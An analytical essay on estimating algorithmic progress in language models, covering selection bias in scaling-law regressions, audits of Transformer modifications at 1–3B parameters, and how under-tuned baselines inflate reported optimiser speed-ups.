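If one lab has both better algorithms and more training data than its rivals in the same year, both lower its models' loss. But the equation can attribute differences within a year only to the amount of data or the size of the model. The fit therefore overestimates the effect of data, so β comes out too high. The yearly gain depends on b/β, so progress appears slower than it was. Because datasets also grew over the years, the fit attributes some of the improvement from better algorithms to data, which makes b too low and reduces the estimate further.

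We would expect a bias in that direction if well-funded labs are ahead on everything. But the bias can also go the other way. A lab with much better algorithms might already have the leading model with a modest dataset, and so have no reason to pay for a larger one. If better algorithms go with less data, the estimates will understate how useful data is and overstate how fast algorithms are improving.

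Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much the simulated labs differ.

To see which case applies, he compares Ho and colleagues' β, about 0.04 in the version he used, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments in which researchers kept the algorithm fixed and varied the data. If b is right and β is nine times too small, the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine reduces the total gain over nine years from 22,000× to about 3×.

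Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons to doubt the factor of nine. The experimental 0.37 describes the loss above a floor, whereas Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor, and total loss falls by a smaller percentage than loss above a floor. Adding a floor hardly changed their exponents, but they say they could not estimate the floor well from their data. They point out that about 80% of their models with known compute lie in a range where rival scaling laws have similar slopes. Their fit implies that loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.05, which is almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020.

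Selection bias also can't explain the whole gap under Whitfill's own formulas. In his simplified model, selection that lowers the estimate of β also raises the estimate of b, by the shortfall in β times the yearly growth in the log of dataset size. A shortfall of 0.33 would account for all of Ho and colleagues' b of 0.038 if datasets had grown by 12% a year. They grew far faster, so if selection caused the whole shortfall, true algorithmic progress would have to be negative.

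The objection still holds even if the factor of nine is wrong. In Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress, a researcher who also worked on the language-model paper concedes that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill adds that it applies to almost any attempt to infer algorithmic progress from models that developers chose to train.

### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It measures how capability rises with compute within a family of models that share a training recipe, so that differences between labs can't distort the slope. It counts any improvement among leading models beyond what added compute explains as algorithmic progress, with a central estimate of 6× a year.

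Only three model families had enough data, though, and all three belong to Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. The study covers 179 models, but its conversion from capability to compute depends on these twelve. The LLaMA slope gives an estimate of 5× a year and the LLaMA 2 slope gives 4×, but the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives 20×, for reasons that remain unclear.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and two colleagues, estimates efficiency gains of 3.5× a year. It measures capability by how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. MIRI's much higher figures come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and from a line fitted to only the most compute-efficient models at each date.

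The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains. The intervals are only roughly comparable because they differ in meaning as well as width.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 124 image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
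| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Most efficient recent models | 16× or 60× | – |

Epoch AI's 2026 review of such work finds that the error bars on estimates for language models range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess is around 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This guess also covers post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Most of the estimates capture post-training poorly because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes.

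Drawing a line through a few models at one level of capability can give wildly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. The post treats such results as obvious outliers and uses the median line instead.

Tuning for benchmarks could inflate even the sensible estimates, because a tuned model needs less compute to reach a given score. A constant amount of tuning would have little effect on the trend, since it would help old and new models alike. But if developers tune more heavily every year, the extra tuning will look like a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's author guesses that the correction is small because models seem to generalise to some extent, but would like a more precise answer. Tuning probably affects the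 doubling time from WikiText and Penn Treebank less than it affects estimates from popular question-answering tests.

### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the cost of running language models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Part of that fall came from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, they looked only at open models, which anyone can host, and divided by the decline in hardware prices. That left an algorithmic gain of about 3× a year, which looks like independent confirmation of Ho and colleagues' figure because the two are almost the same.

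*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the agreement is a coincidence. Ho and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train a model, while the price data concern inference, which means running a model already trained. The essay attributes most of the fall in inference cost to distillation. If the distilled copy is a tenth the size of the original and scores nearly as well, running it costs roughly a tenth as much. But a developer had to train the large model first, so the total compute used to reach that score has gone up slightly. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than usual, which takes more compute in training but makes the model cheaper to run.

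The essay makes a similar complaint about a third figure, a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's description includes improvements in how well software uses the hardware. A company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, drop to 40% after buying more chips because they are harder to coordinate, and then work its way back to 60%. The last step looks like a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips counts the same compute twice, because utilisation has only returned to where it started. The essay's author says they have no experience of training language models and are unsure what Amodei meant.

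I find the distinction between training and inference convincing whatever the exact share of distillation. It weakens one argument in Epoch AI's post, which treats Amodei's figure as corroboration, because three estimates of different quantities can't confirm one another by being close. The distinction also affects Tadepalli's recent pooled estimate of about 2.5× a year (range 1.5× to 7.5×), which combines the inference figure, as the main source, with three estimates from training. Tadepalli says explicitly that his model of automated research needs inference efficiency, and that he adds the training estimates only because the inference figure comes from a few open models over a short period.

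### Where more models stop helping

With a wide sample, the estimate doesn't depend on a single baseline or target score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the regression as in effect averaging over many performance levels, but also as needing a lot of data and assuming a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. The samples so far are too small to establish whether efficiency grew equally fast in different kinds of network.

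In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to the non-Transformers alone and got a doubling time of 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for the full sample. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the match is almost no evidence that the two groups progressed at the same rate. It is also unclear from the data whether gains depend on scale, because equations in which the scaling exponents change over time, or differ between Transformers and other networks, predicted the left-out models about as well as the preferred equation.

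Collecting more models of the usual kind would narrow the intervals but would not solve this, because compute, data and algorithms all improved together. Hardly anyone trains a 2014 method with a modern budget. According to one reply in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the vision study, models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help substantially. But training some specially could mislead, according to the same reply, because methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and few people work on making new methods run well on small budgets. Whitfill prefers an experiment in which researchers assign the algorithm or the compute themselves, so that a developer's skill and budget can't determine both.

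## Testing Transformer changes in one shared setup

A controlled audit is close to the experiment Whitfill asks for. Researchers re-implement many published changes to one architecture in a single codebase, then train every version on the same data with the same compute and settings. This tests whether a gain still appears with someone else's code and training recipe. Two audits of the Transformer, from 2021 and 2026, found no clear gain from most of the changes. Both audits tested only Transformers, so they provide little evidence about other architectures.

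### The 2021 audit

Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, asked why researchers had adopted so few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer. They re-implemented more than 40 of these changes. Their baseline was about the size of T5-Base, a Google language model, with 223 million parameters (weights). They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of web text, and then further on language understanding, summarisation and answering questions from memory. Separately, they trained each version from scratch to translate English into German. For nearly every version, they kept the optimiser and its settings the same and held either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant.

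Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mainly of three kinds:

- **Small changes.** SwiGLU, a different nonlinear function inside each layer, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 at no cost in speed. RMS Norm, a simpler way of rescaling values inside the network, lowered it to 1.821 and made training about 5% faster.
- **Changes that made the model bigger or slower.** The Switch Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, reached 1.758 but had five times as many parameters. A method called mixture of softmaxes reached 1.821 at roughly two thirds of the baseline's speed.
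- **Changes that came from the same codebase.** The Switch Transformer belongs here too, along with some versions of the Synthesizer, which replaces part of the Transformer's attention mechanism.

The third group raises the most doubt about whether the gains generalise, because part of the gain may come from how well the change suits the codebase.

Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the failures. They doubted that their codebase was unusual, because one of the Transformer's inventors had written its Transformer code and the codebase had produced many leading results. They also doubted that their tasks were unusual, because the tasks covered most of the common uses. To check for mistakes, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They doubted that unsuitable settings were to blame, because they thought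 a really useful change shouldn't depend much on settings, and a few more methods should have worked by chance if settings were the problem. They found the fifth explanation plausible, that changes to the Transformer often don't transfer.

They did test other settings for one change, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. After a short training run, it had a loss of 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, still well above the baseline.

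They ended by recommending that anyone proposing a change try it in several unrelated codebases and on many tasks, keep the settings fixed as far as possible, and report the mean and spread of several runs.

### Nineteen newer changes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer changes and a larger model. They tested 19 changes, though they report 20 modifications because they count the baseline. The baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and resembles Meta's Llama 2. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same AdamW settings, and kept compute within 0.13% of the baseline's. The main score is the average over 12 standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and reading. The baseline scored 48.3%.

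Six changes did better than the baseline by more than two standard deviations of the noise, six did worse by more than two, and seven fell in between. The table shows the first twelve, plus two of the seven that Zhao and colleagues also tried at 3 billion parameters. Differences are in percentage points.

| Change | What it does | 1.2B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Lets attention ignore some tokens completely | +0.93 | +0.95 |
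| HybridNorm | Rescales values before attention but after the rest of the layer | +0.67 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Rescales both before and after each part of a layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | Uses a squared nonlinear function | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets parts of the attention mechanism mask tokens for other parts | +0.45 | +1.07 |
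| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Combines QK-Norm with a relative of SwiGLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one attention pattern from another | −0.50 | – |
| LayerScale | Starts each layer's contribution near zero | −0.91 | – |
| Hyper-Connections | Replaces the shortcut around each layer with several | −2.03 | training failed |
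| AttnRes | Replaces the shortcut with a learned mix of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Sharpens attention as the text gets longer | −6.21 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Scores each token independently of the others | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The largest gain was less than one point, while three of the losses exceeded six points. On average, the changes on this list made a standard model worse.

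### How far to trust the statistics

Retraining a model with a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights, slightly changes its score. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. They used the standard deviation of those scores, 0.21 points, as their *noise floor*. They divided each change's difference from the baseline score by 0.21 and converted the result into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

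If none of the 19 changes had any effect, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one passed a test at the usual 5% level by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62). The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. After correction, two of the six gains, Softpick (p = 0.00015) and HybridNorm (p = 0.027), were still significant, as were five of the six losses.

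These p-values are too small because the calculation treats 0.21 points as the true standard deviation, when it is an estimate from three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true value plausibly lies between about half and six times the estimate, or 0.11 to 1.3 points. If it were 1.3 points, noise could easily explain any gain in the table at 1.2 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that intervals based on three runs are too narrow.

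They also trained Softpick three times, which allows a test that accounts for this uncertainty and gives a p-value of 0.0053. They point out that a test of one method does not become less reliable as the catalogue grows, but they chose Softpick for repeat runs because it was the strongest method of its type. Multiplying its p-value by 19 gives about 0.10, which misses the usual threshold. The same multiplication raises QK-Norm's p-value from 0.015 to 0.29.

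Still, Softpick's gain is probably real. Its repeat runs scored 49.05% and 49.31%, close to the 49.22% that got it selected. If the first run had been lucky, the repeats would probably have scored lower. If all three methods are equally noisy, pooling their repeat runs gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points and a corrected p-value of about 0.01 for Softpick. The same calculation gives about 0.25 for HybridNorm, which had only one run at this size. Softpick's is therefore the audit's only fairly well-supported gain at 1.2 billion parameters, while HybridNorm's result is promising but has not been repeated.

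It is also unclear whether the noise floor includes the effect of data order. Zhao and colleagues state in one place that each seed also changed the order of the training data, and in another that the order was always the same. If the order was fixed, the true noise from run to run may be larger than the noise floor.

A repeat of the baseline on different chips provides a check on the noise floor. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the average scores were almost identical, at 48.20% and 48.21%, but individual tests moved by up to 2.9 points in either direction and happened to cancel out. If the movements were independent, the averages would typically differ by about 0.35 points, so their agreement to a hundredth of a point was luck. A typical difference of 0.35 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25 for a single run, which is close to the 0.21 from the three seeds, so the noise floor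 seems to be about right.

### The step to 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the versions, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters. They kept the number of tokens and the settings the same, so each run took about 2.5 times as much compute. Three versions failed because the numbers inside the network grew out of control. Of these, only HybridNorm had looked useful at the smaller size. It failed with all three seeds, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The failures came between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, soon after the learning rate reached its peak. Placing the rescaling after a layer is also known to make deep Transformers harder to train.

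The other seven candidates all finished and beat the baseline, but their order changed a lot. QK-Norm with GeGLU went from the second-smallest gain of the seven to the largest, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the smaller experiments can show whether a change helps but not which change will help most.

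All seven gains at 3 billion parameters were measured against the same single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every gain is too large by the same amount. The average gain rose from 0.5 points at the smaller size to 1.2 at the larger one, which could be because the changes help more at scale or because the baseline run was poor. The smallest gain would vanish only if the baseline had scored about 0.9 points too low, which is more than four times the noise floor at 1.2 billion parameters. All seven changes therefore probably do help at 3 billion parameters, but it is much less certain that their benefit grows with scale.

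The larger baseline also lets us express the audit's sensitivity in compute. Going from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters used 2.5 times the compute and raised the baseline's score by 1.6 points. At that rate, a change needs to be worth about 1.3× in compute to stand out from the noise by two standard deviations, and about 1.4× to pass the Bonferroni correction. This conversion is rough because it relies on one run, which spent all of the extra compute on size. But it means that Zhao and colleagues would normally call a change with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2× indistinguishable from the baseline. Ten such gains would multiply to about 6× if they were independent, so a good part of algorithmic progress could consist of improvements too small for this audit to detect.

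### When loss and test scores disagree

Researchers often compare architectures by validation loss because it takes little compute to measure and isn't very noisy. Zhao and colleagues argue that these comparisons can be badly misleading. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average test score was 16 points lower. SSMax and AttnRes had nearly the same test score, although SSMax's loss was 3% above the baseline's and AttnRes's was 13% above.

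However, by Ho and colleagues' fit, making up a 2.4% difference in loss takes about 1.6 times as much compute. The difference is also about four times the gap between the two baseline runs on different chips. Anyone who ranked the methods by loss would still have rejected sigmoid attention and SSMax, but would have underestimated how badly they did. Loss is less helpful for identifying the gains. QK-Norm and Softpick lowered it by 0.012 and 0.008, both less than the 0.015 difference between the two baseline runs.

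The 16-point figure doesn't match the results Zhao and colleagues describe for individual tests. They report that sigmoid attention fell from 42% to almost zero on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and lost 3 to 8 points on each of the other eleven tests. That is an average loss of 6 to 11 points. For SSMax, they describe losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every test, which can't average to 6.2 unless scores on the remaining tests fell sharply, and they report no such drop.

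If the averages are right, the sigmoid result is also odd because sigmoid attention scored 32% on these twelve tests, where random guessing would score about 31%. A model that predicts text almost as well as the baseline should beat guessing by more than that, particularly since software for such tests usually picks the answer the model rates most probable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid attention is spread too thinly to pick out the one word that matters. That could explain the LAMBADA score, but it would hardly explain the other scores.

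Another possible explanation is that the test texts may have differed in length from the training texts. Their version of sigmoid attention divides by n, the length of the text, and SSMax multiplies by the logarithm of n. All the training and validation texts had 1,024 tokens, while many test questions are much shorter. If the test code used the real length, a 100-token question would make the output of sigmoid attention about ten times larger than in training and SSMax's attention about a third less sharp. Validation loss would not reveal the problem, because the validation texts were as long as the training texts. This is speculation, and Softpick's formula also contains n without apparent problems, although there n only sets a small cut-off. Scoring the models on short validation texts would settle the question with little computation.

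Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of whole architecture families that found a smaller gap of the same kind, and the 2021 audit contains another example. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between layers, had a loss only 2% above the baseline and a slightly better translation score, but it scored 54 on language understanding, compared with 72 for the baseline. Across all the versions in that audit, the rank correlation between loss and task performance was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for answering questions.

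Task scores can be misleading too. The version with GeLU, another nonlinear function, had the same final loss as the 2021 baseline but scored four points higher on language understanding. Several versions with a clearly worse loss also beat the baseline on that test, so the baseline's score may simply have been low. Narang and colleagues repeated only the early part of training, five times per model, and did not measure how much the task scores vary. A compute-equivalent gain based on one test and one run could therefore be too high or too low.

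### Whether these were the published methods

Some of the methods in the 2026 audit differ from the ones their inventors published. The most surprising case is Softpick, its best result at 1.2 billion parameters. Attention normally uses the softmax function, which turns a list of scores x into positive weights that add up to 1. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced it with

ReLU(e^(xᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

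where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Zhao and colleagues instead used ReLU(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n), which removes every token whose weight is below average. They describe it as a variant from the original paper, but it is a different function and may behave differently. Zuhri and colleagues found that their own version matched softmax at 340 million parameters and was clearly worse at 1.8 billion, with a 0.12 higher training loss and lower accuracy on all four of their question-answering and word-prediction tests. So the audit's best-supported gain belongs to a formula that Zhao and colleagues wrote, and the published formula failed to scale when its inventors tried it.

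Implementation details may also explain some of the failures. In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) found that sigmoid attention matched softmax at 1 billion parameters, with an average score of 49.5 against 49.4 on texts of 2,048 tokens. Their recipe subtracts log n from every attention score at the start of training, to keep the outputs of attention small. They found that an older recipe, which divides by a power of n, performed worse without a suitable starting value for this offset. Zhao and colleagues divided by n and started the offset at zero. Even the recommended recipe fell a point behind softmax on texts of 4,096 tokens until Ramapuram and colleagues added another rescaling step.

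Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, designed SSMax to handle texts much longer than those in training, a use the audit did not measure. In ordinary training, it lowered the loss by only about 0.008 in a model with 162 million parameters. The n in SSMax is the number of tokens that each position can see, so it varies within a text, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a single value for the whole training length.

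*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that keeps several copies of the signal and learns how to mix them before and after each layer. This mixing is the most important part of the method, but Tencent's codebase could not easily support it, so Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler version with a running average. When Zhu and colleagues stopped their own model from learning the mixing weights, its loss rose by 0.021, which is most of the roughly 0.03 reduction the method achieved on a model with 1 billion parameters.

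Zhao and colleagues suggest that Hyper-Connections may need a very large model, and they say the original result came from one with 671 billion parameters. But Zhu and colleagues reported gains at 1 and 7 billion parameters. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which uses only part of its network for each token, converged 1.8 times faster with Hyper-Connections. The simplification is therefore a more likely reason for the failure than model size.

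The reason AttnRes failed is less clear. Zhao and colleagues checked their code line by line against the original paper and attribute the failure to scale or architecture. However, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper on a later variant, gives a formula for AttnRes that differs from theirs in two ways. It starts the learned vector that sets the mix of layers at zero instead of at small random values, and it omits their division by the square root of the network's width. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, that division makes the mix about 45 times less responsive to changes in the vector, so the mix may have stayed close to a plain average of the earlier layers for much of training.

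Variants of both methods appear in larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model with a constrained form of Hyper-Connections. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed the constraint in *mHC* to keep training stable by restoring the ability of ordinary shortcuts to pass a signal through unchanged. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a form of AttnRes that groups layers into blocks. Adoption doesn't prove that a method saves compute, but it makes it hard to conclude from the audit that these ideas are useless.

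Narang and colleagues had reduced this risk by writing to the inventors. Zhao and colleagues do not report doing so.

### One recipe for every method

The main objection to both audits is that a single recipe favours the standard Transformer over modified versions, because researchers have spent years finding settings that suit the standard design. LayerScale may have been disadvantaged in this way. It starts each layer's contribution at a ten-thousandth of its normal size, and Zhao and colleagues think it may have learned too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens. They also trained HybridNorm at 3 billion parameters with the learning rate it had used at 1.2 billion, and when it failed they did not try a lower one. Even Narang and colleagues made exceptions, switching two families of methods to a different optimiser because those methods did so much better with it.

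Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method separately would bring back the problem they set out to remove. If one method gets more tuning than another, its advantage may come from the tuning, as the earlier example of the LSTM with dropout shows. They also note that QK-Norm and Softpick improved performance under the shared recipe, so a method can pass the test.

The reply is a good argument against tuning only the new methods, but it doesn't justify tuning none of them. Researchers could give the baseline and every new method the same number of tuning attempts, as some comparisons of optimisers do. The obstacle is computing time. Each of the smaller runs occupied eight chips for about 16 hours, so 25 attempts for each of the 20 versions would take 64,000 chip-hours, about 20 times as much as the main experiment and its repeats. A compromise that would take less time is to retune only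 the learning rate, and only for the methods that failed.

Tuning the Universal Transformer narrowed its gap to the baseline from 0.22 to 0.08, partly by making the model slightly larger. The model still trailed the baseline, and the experiment is sometimes taken to show that tuning makes little difference. But a result for one method can't show how the other 40 would have done with tuning.

"Does not transfer" therefore means only that a change, as the auditors implemented it, brings no detectable gain to someone who changes nothing else. The audits found this for most of the changes. This is good evidence that published gains overstate what a small team will get by copying an idea into its own code. A large developer has the resources to retune, and its gain could be much bigger. Forecasts of progress at the frontier depend on the retuned gain, which the audits measured only for the Universal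 Transformer.

A high failure rate doesn't imply slow progress either, because the best changes become part of the baseline. SwiGLU and RMS Norm were among the successful changes in 2021, and by 2026 both were part of the standard model that new methods had to beat. GeGLU and SwiGLU nearly tied in the first audit, and did so again in a model five times the size.

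## Comparing optimisers after tuning the baseline

Both audits used the same settings for every method. Optimiser researchers more often tune each method separately, but those who invent an optimiser have more reason to tune it than to tune AdamW.

Suppose AdamW needs 10 billion tokens to reach some loss with its default learning rate and 5 billion with a better one. A new optimiser, carefully tuned, needs 4.5 billion. Its inventors compare it with AdamW at the default learning rate and report a gain of 10/4.5, or 2.2×. A lab that already uses the better learning rate switches to the new optimiser and gains 5/4.5, or 1.1×. The other factor of two in the reported gain came from tuning AdamW's learning rate, which doesn't require a new optimiser.

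The token counts are made up, but the factor of two is realistic. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the learning rate in GPT-3's published recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Several papers that introduced new optimisers had used this recipe for their baseline. Its peak learning rate is 0.0006, while the best rate Wen and colleagues found for AdamW at 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times as high.

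### Two earlier warnings

The problem is older than current language models. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent networks that had apparently outperformed it: the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which came from an automated architecture search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and a few other settings for each network. The table shows perplexity on Penn Treebank (lower is better) for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters.

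| Network | Published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first after retuning. Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 statistically robust, so its lead over NAS is small but probably real. They think the RHN gained less from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it more while developing it, which is hard to avoid. By Ho and colleagues' fit, the LSTM's improvement equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress, although some of that improvement may come from extra shortcuts between the layers.

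Tuned settings didn't carry over well between datasets either. On WikiText-2, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned on Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2 (lower is better). NAS scored 69.8 after tuning on WikiText-2, so whether the LSTM beat it depended on which dataset the LSTM was tuned on. Finding good settings took about 1,500 training runs per network, which is practical only for small networks.

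*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) identifies a second way to handicap a baseline. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of training, and a model tends to perform best only once the rate has finished falling. Suppose AdamW and a new method are both scheduled for 100,000 steps, which take AdamW ten hours and the new method eight. After eight hours the new method has finished, while AdamW is at step 80,000 and its learning rate is still too high. The new method looks better, but an AdamW run scheduled to finish in eight hours might have matched it.

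Kaddour and colleagues gave every method a fixed time budget and fully decayed the learning rate within it. They used the language models BERT and T5 to test two optimisers, Lion and Sophia, and four other ways of saving compute. With 24 hours of training, none of the six improved on the baseline's downstream performance. On BERT's language-understanding tests, Lion scored 71.4 and Sophia 72.3, against 77.9 for the baseline, AdamW.

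Layer stacking, one of the other methods, trains a shallow network first and then duplicates its layers. It helped T5 in a six-hour run, scoring 38.9 against the baseline's 34.2. With 24 hours, layer stacking scored 38.9 and the baseline 39.5. Someone who ran only the six-hour comparison would have reported a real gain that disappears with a larger training budget.

### Eleven optimisers, each with its own settings

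Wen and colleagues tried to avoid both problems when comparing AdamW with ten other optimisers. They trained models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all with one architecture similar to Llama 2, and compared only finished runs. The training data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

The rivals fall into two main groups. AdamW and its relatives are *scalar-based*, meaning that they adjust each weight separately. AdamW's update to a weight w is

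w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

where m is a running average of the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), v is a running average of its square, ε is a tiny constant and η is the learning rate. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

*Matrix-based* optimisers treat a layer's weights as a table and transform the whole update at once. Muon, the best known, keeps a running average of each layer's gradient. This average is a matrix M that can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly the update points in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become 1, and a few directions no longer dominate the update. Computing the decomposition exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still updates the embeddings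 and the output layer.

The tuning had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They identified the settings whose best value depended on scale, such as the learning rate, and retuned only those for six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

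To measure a gain, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the rival optimiser's loss. The speed-up is that amount divided by the amount the rival used. This is close to a compute-equivalent gain, but it leaves out the rival's extra computation, which they put at under 10% per step with a good implementation.

| Optimiser | Type | Speed-up claimed by others | Measured up to 520M parameters | Measured at 1.2B |
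|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Matrix | 2× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| SOAP | Matrix | 1.4× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× | about 1.1× |
| MARS | Scalar | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Cautious AdamW | Scalar | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Sophia | Approximates curvature | 2× | no significant gain | – |

The SOAP paper made the most accurate claim and was one of the few to tune the baseline separately. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. So even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the codebase is wrong.

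At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, which differs from AdamW only in how it uses the running average. Average scores on ten downstream tests were 67.15 for AdamW, 66.98 for Muon and 66.70 for NAdamW. An overhead approaching 10% would also cancel most of a 1.1× saving in data. Extrapolating from 16 much smaller runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

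Rankings also changed within a run. The loss curves of two optimisers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so the optimiser with the lower loss halfway through often did not have the lower loss at the end. The amount of training data also affected the rankings. Muon was best at one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at eight times.

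These results support the objection to using one recipe for every method. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, Kron with about 0.5 and AdamW with about 0.1. In one comparison, doubling SOAP's best learning rate eliminated its advantage over MARS.

### Whether Muon's gain shrinks with size

The fall from 1.4× to 1.1× is disputed. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser called Shampoo stayed about 1.4× faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly on the smallest model, then used theoretical rules to scale the settings up. Their paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, responds to an earlier version of the study by Wen and colleagues.

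The rules for adjusting settings as a network gets wider differ between optimisers. AdamW's learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to the width, but Muon's should stay the same for the hidden layers. Weight decay should fall with width for all of them. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate by AdamW's rule, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1×. An under-tuned baseline makes a new method's gain look too large, whereas bad settings for the new method can make its gain seem to disappear with scale.

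It could partly explain the earlier result. Wen and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate for size but classed its weight decay as a setting that didn't need adjusting. They also checked their formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, where it came within 0.003 of the best loss, so its accuracy for Muon at that size is unknown.

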